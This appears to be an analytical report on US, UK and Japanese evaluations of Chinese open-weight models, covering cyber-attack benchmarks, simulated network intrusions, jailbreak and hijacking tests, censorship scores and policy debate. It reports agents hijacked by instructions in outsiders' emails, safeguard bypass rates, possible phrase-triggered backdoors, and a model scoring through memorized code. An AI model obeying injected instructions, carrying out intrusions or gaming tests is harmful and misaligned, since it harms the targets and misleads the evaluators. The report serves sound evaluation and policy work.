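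GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in July, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 led with 70.5%, ahead of Mythos Preview at 65.6%, while GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%. In its combined estimate, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skill equal to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench later that month. In that comparison, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2's score as 24% instead of 21.4% without explaining the change, so differences of two or three points between reports mean little. Kimi K3 often got part of the way to a working attack, but it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

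The two institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must work through the steps without help, using at most 100 million tokens. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of ten.

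Even one success in ten attempts matters, because an attacker can try again. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also noted that, unlike a real network, the simulation has no defenders or defensive software, does not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms, and is designed so that a route to the goal exists.

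### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically on cyber tasks and gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). People who download the weights can run the model without these systems.

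In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In the spring, CAISI had estimated that PRC models trailed by about eight months in overall ability.

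Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on the same model, and its results show how easily the test setup can distort scores. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After it changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

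An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have reported that Z.ai's new model was nearly harmless. CAISI follows developers' recommendations on preserving a model's reasoning, which should guard against this fault, but its check against published scores might have missed it.

After the correction, the Japanese results fit the others fairly well. GLM-5.2's 3.37 points are 21% of the maximum, almost exactly CAISI's July figure. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai reported about 8.7 points and CAISI about 9.8. CAISI's figure should be higher than the Japanese institute's, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and the institute made one attempt.

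GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks in the Japanese test, while GLM-5.2 achieved it on none. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each. The institute cautioned that it had tested V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser, and that the model's training data may have included published material about these flaws. The test also starts from known flaws, so a high score is not evidence that a model can discover new ones.

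### Outside estimates of the cyber gap

UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on short tasks and in simulated networks. On the 70 short tasks, which The Decoder says cover areas such as web attacks and cryptography at four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed.

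Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, a longer lag than the four months CAISI reports.

| Evaluator | Model | Basis | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Exploits and hacking puzzles | about 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
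| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's cyber assessment | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates differ on whether GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by four months or by six to seven, and the difference in exploit-building skill is large. Four months before its release was April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before was January or February, when the best closed models were much weaker at building exploits.

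Two companies tested GLM-5.3 using methods that do not give a result in months. Irregular, an AI security firm, used 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring a model to plan and carry out an attack in several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical.

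Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 finds flaws that testers have planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had memorized in training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot the change without much analysis, so its score overstates its skill at finding unknown flaws. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this is a general problem with tests on public code rather than a weakness specific to the Chinese model.

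Anthropic's test produced the smallest gap, with GLM-5.3 building working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people regard open-weight models as dangerous. But the near-tie does not make Anthropic's own model look better, and CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute all found GLM-5.3 unusually strong for an open-weight model. The bypass rates have less independent support, and they again compare a protected American product with a model that users can run without outside filters.

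Differences in task length probably explain much of the spread in these results. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting individual flaws, but completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 likewise trailed by four months on UK AISI's short tasks and by seven months in its simulated networks. A single figure for the cyber lag is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks.

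## Censorship, adoption and the political use of the reports

### How CAISI measures censorship

CAISI tests for censorship by asking a model about politically sensitive subjects and comparing its answers with a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the average share of those points that the answers agree with. CAISI used 190 questions, according to Remler (2026) in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The questions cover Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, including the Tiananmen Square massacre and more obscure subjects such as China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. CAISI asked them in Mandarin and English.

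If the list has five talking points for a question and the model's answer agrees with one, the answer scores 20%. CAISI averages these scores over all the questions, so an overall score of 20% could come from a model that repeats a fifth of the talking points in every answer, or from one that repeats all of them on a fifth of the questions and none on the rest. The definition also seems to give no weight to refusals, the most familiar kind of censorship, because a model that declines to discuss Tiananmen repeats no talking points.

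In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American reference models. That average covers very different models, as the scores given by Remler, Ticong and CAISI show:

| Model | Question set | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reference models | 2025 DeepSeek report | 1.4 to 3.6% in all | 1.4 to 3.6% in all |
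| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2025 DeepSeek report | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 2025 DeepSeek report | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | 2025 DeepSeek report | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Larger, later set | 7% | about 26% |

In English, the original R1 agreed with fewer talking points than any of the American models. In Chinese, R1-0528's score was at least seven times as high as any American model's. Kimi K2 Thinking's scores come from a larger question set and are not comparable with the rows above, but CAISI also ran R1-0528 on that set and found the two models about equally censored in Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

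The scores don't support Remler's conclusion that Chinese systems are becoming more aligned with the CCP "with each newer, better model". V3.1 came out about three months after R1-0528 and scored less than half as high in Chinese and less than a third as high in English. In December 2025, CAISI still called R1-0528 the most censored PRC model it had tested.

The evidence for a difference between languages is stronger. All four Chinese models in the table scored 7 to 19 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English, so a company that checks a model only in English may badly underestimate what its Chinese-speaking customers will see. CAISI ran the weights itself, so a filter in a developer's app can't have caused the difference.

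The test is weaker evidence of intent. Chinese regulations require developers to screen their training data and make their systems reflect "core socialist values". Remler thinks both requirements probably contribute to the scores, but says some of the bias may emerge from the data without anyone planning it. The jump from R1 to R1-0528 suggests that DeepSeek changed something in training, because the supply of Chinese text is very unlikely to have changed much in four months, and the English score rose almost as much as the Chinese one.

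CAISI also didn't measure how the censorship affects users, most of whom presumably never ask about Tiananmen. But the censorship may affect ordinary work too. Remler cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the party considers sensitive.

### Other studies of censorship

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used different questions and reached a broadly similar result. The researchers wrote 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news and put them to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o and human annotators assessed the 7,200 answers. R1's answers contained propaganda and anti-American bias substantially more often than the OpenAI model's, and the amount varied by language.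 Using one OpenAI model to help grade another is a weakness, though the human annotators provide some check.

*DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025), an Internet Governance Project article, reports a very different experience with R1 and disputes the popular claim that DeepSeek is a propaganda machine. Without any advanced jailbreaking, the model called Xi a dictator, described forced labor in Xinjiang and predicted that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably fail. These answers are compatible with CAISI's low English score for the original R1, but the article appeared in March 2025 and is no guide to R1-0528, which DeepSeek released in May.

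Developers who build on a Chinese model may not be able to train the bias out. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers struggled to remove "information guidance", the party's policy of steering public opinion by shaping content as well as blocking it. The bias can also affect subjects that CAISI's questions may not cover. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, an Estonian report found that DeepSeek inserted official Chinese positions into answers about the war in Ukraine. When asked about atrocities in Bucha, the model added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

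CAISI has published no censorship scores for any 2026 model, so its work can't show whether censorship has since increased or decreased. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked Lutnick about this in August. Khanna (2026) quoted the AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to study PRC models for alignment with CCP talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". That phrase gives the Commerce Department some room to withhold results, but CAISI may also have stopped running the test.

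### Downloads and use

NIST announced in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. The percentage is so large partly because it is measured from the month when DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous.

According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face a month after its release as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. These ratios imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. DeepSeek did better against gpt-oss in queries. Its V3.1 model received 97.5 million in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Ticong puts that at about 25% more than gpt-oss received in its first month.

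Downloads are a poor measure of use. One download can serve a company with a million customers, while an automated test system may fetch the same files every day. People who use DeepSeek's app or pay for access to its servers don't download anything. Far fewer people have a reason to download Moonshot's largest models, which need a data center, than the smallest version of gpt-oss, which runs on a high-end consumer graphics card.

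Copies of the models are also hard to track. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees instead asked companies that use the models, and obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. They found that PRC models are already widely used across the American economy.

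Three companies are a small sample. Remler reports that the three most-used models on OpenRouter in early 2026 were all Chinese, but OpenRouter is popular mainly with start-ups. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), recommends basing policy on a detailed understanding of how people deploy the models. Despite their limits, both pieces of evidence are closer to that.

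### How officials presented the results

In NIST's announcement, Lutnick presented the first report as a contest, calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates" and argued that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In a post on X the next day, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, he added that letting adversaries control AI "poses serious risks to our security".

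His conclusion goes beyond what the tests showed. An agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email is dangerous wherever its developer is based, and a lower software engineering score makes a model less useful without making it a security risk. CAISI did not test whether the Chinese government can control a model that someone else is running.

CAISI's wording has since become plainer. The 2025 headline contained the phrase "shortcomings and risks", while the titles of the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro just name the model. For GLM-5.2, CAISI called the results on safeguards and security "mixed" and wrote that the model appeared "potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models.

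People in Washington used the 2025 report to support different policies. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped it would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) wanted tighter export controls on chip technology. In FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), he argued that DeepSeek's near-parity in science and mathematics showed that the existing controls were insufficient. The scores are compatible with both Lutnick's view that they show American dominance and Burnham's view that they show rapid Chinese progress.

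Burnham also mixed up two of the findings. He wrote that testers got DeepSeek's models to comply with malicious user requests, such as stealing passwords and running malware. In CAISI's tests, the models did these things when an outsider hijacked an agent, not when a user asked.

By July 2026 the argument in Washington was about China catching up. On 17 July David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called Kimi K3 "concerning" because it had taken first place on Frontend Code Arena, a public leaderboard. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he was arguing for a hands-off approach to regulating AI at home. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their less alarming assessment of the model's cyber skill.

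That summer it was in doubt whether CAISI would keep publishing. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) noted that an executive order of 2 June had assigned other agencies, including the National Security Agency, to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capability. He cited the two DeepSeek reports as a reason to let CAISI continue. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the letter, so any order to stop publishing either didn't last or didn't cover all Chinese models. CAISI's leadership was also unstable. Khanna wrote that one head lost the job after four days in April and that the next resigned in July after three months.

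### The House report and the 72-hour proposal

The House committees' joint report relies on CAISI's work for one of its main warnings. The House Homeland Security Committee cites NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It also cites an American developer, evidently Anthropic, which found that the model builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity.

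NIST's finding alone can't support this conclusion, because it ranks GLM-5.3 only among open-weight models. CAISI's estimate of a four-month cyber lag supports it, but Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months does not. The committees' statement is therefore defensible for exploit-building but less well supported for cyber skill as a whole.

The committees compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. They recall that a House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, that small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. They expect Chinese models to be even harder to remove. They also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants. That finding is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's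 claim of American dominance a year earlier.

In *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, Remler complained that the Commerce Department had released only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after CAISI had finished the work. He proposed that the department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major release from seven Chinese developers. Each assessment would include at least the hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship tests from 2025. Congress would provide $10–20 million a year. He also wants the government to ask whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, such as the ability to run a cyberattack on its own, rather than how many months it trails its American rivals.

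The second idea seems sound, since the existence of a better American model doesn't help a hospital under attack. The deadline has practical problems. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after releasing the model, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks, so CAISI could not have tested either on its own servers within 72 hours of the announcement. Haste also makes mistakes more likely, such as the faulty set-up that at first made GLM-5.3 look nearly harmless in the Japanese test. Remler answers that even a preliminary evaluation is better than letting American companies adopt the models with no independent assessment. A deadline that ran from the release of the weights, with a fuller report to follow, would solve most of these problems.

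### Critics and defenders

Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, called the 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he cites the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's statement as signs that the report was industrial policy. The government did want to promote American AI, and NIST said so. CAISI's later results are some evidence that this goal did not dictate its scores, because an office trying to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to report that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than a comparable American model, or that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2.

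Political influence is easier to find in decisions about what to publish and when. Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not make up their minds.

Hartford also objects that CAISI found no backdoor, spyware or theft of data. He is right, but NIST alleged none of these in its announcement. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, did charge that DeepSeek's app sends data back to China. Hartford accepts that the app raises a real problem with data, but complains that NIST blurred the difference between using the app and running the weights on one's own hardware by counting downloads while warning about national security. Remler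 agrees that a model running entirely on American hardware sends no data to China.

Hartford invites readers to run DeepSeek's weights with a network monitor and see that no data leaves the machine. This is a fair test of whether the weights send data by themselves, but it does not test for hijacking, which can send data out through the owner's own email account. It also would not reveal a backdoor that changes the model's answers only when a particular phrase appears. CAISI has published no search for such a backdoor, so its reports are not evidence for or against one.

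Hartford also objects that CAISI treated normal properties of open models as a Chinese danger. He wrongly says it compared DeepSeek with no other open models, when gpt-oss was one of the four American models. But CAISI did leave out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and NIST's announcement gives only one jailbreak figure for the American models together, so its readers can't see the result for gpt-oss, which Hartford calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak".

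GLM-5.2's hijacking results suggest that weak resistance is not inevitable in open models or Chinese ones, which fits Hartford's explanation that DeepSeek had spent too little on safety training. Remler nevertheless wrote in August, after CAISI had published the GLM-5.2 results, that no Chinese model would "come close" to passing a standard for trustworthy AI. His standard would also cover jailbreaks, backdoors and ideological alignment, and CAISI has not published results for GLM-5.2 on backdoors or ideological alignment.

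Remler's deeper disagreement with Hartford is about the Chinese state. In *Red Lines* he accepts that any capable model without safeguards carries some risks, but he attributes the most serious ones to China's political system. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services and to report security flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. Benchmark scores cannot confirm or refute this argument, because it concerns what Beijing could demand of DeepSeek or Z.ai in the future.

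Hartford's claim that CAISI tested only for Chinese bias is stronger. The Action Plan called for exactly that, but it means GPT-5's low score shows only that the model seldom repeats CCP positions. The score would be the same even if the model often repeated American government positions.

To answer the charge of protectionism, Remler proposes more joint testing with allies, like the British-American assessment of Kimi K3, and standards that apply equally to American and foreign models. Joint tests would make it harder for one government to shape the results. But he also wants to use the results to justify restrictions on Chinese models and calls for the United States to "go on offense" against the companies that make them. Critics like Hartford are unlikely to see tests commissioned for that purpose as neutral, even if Britain takes part.
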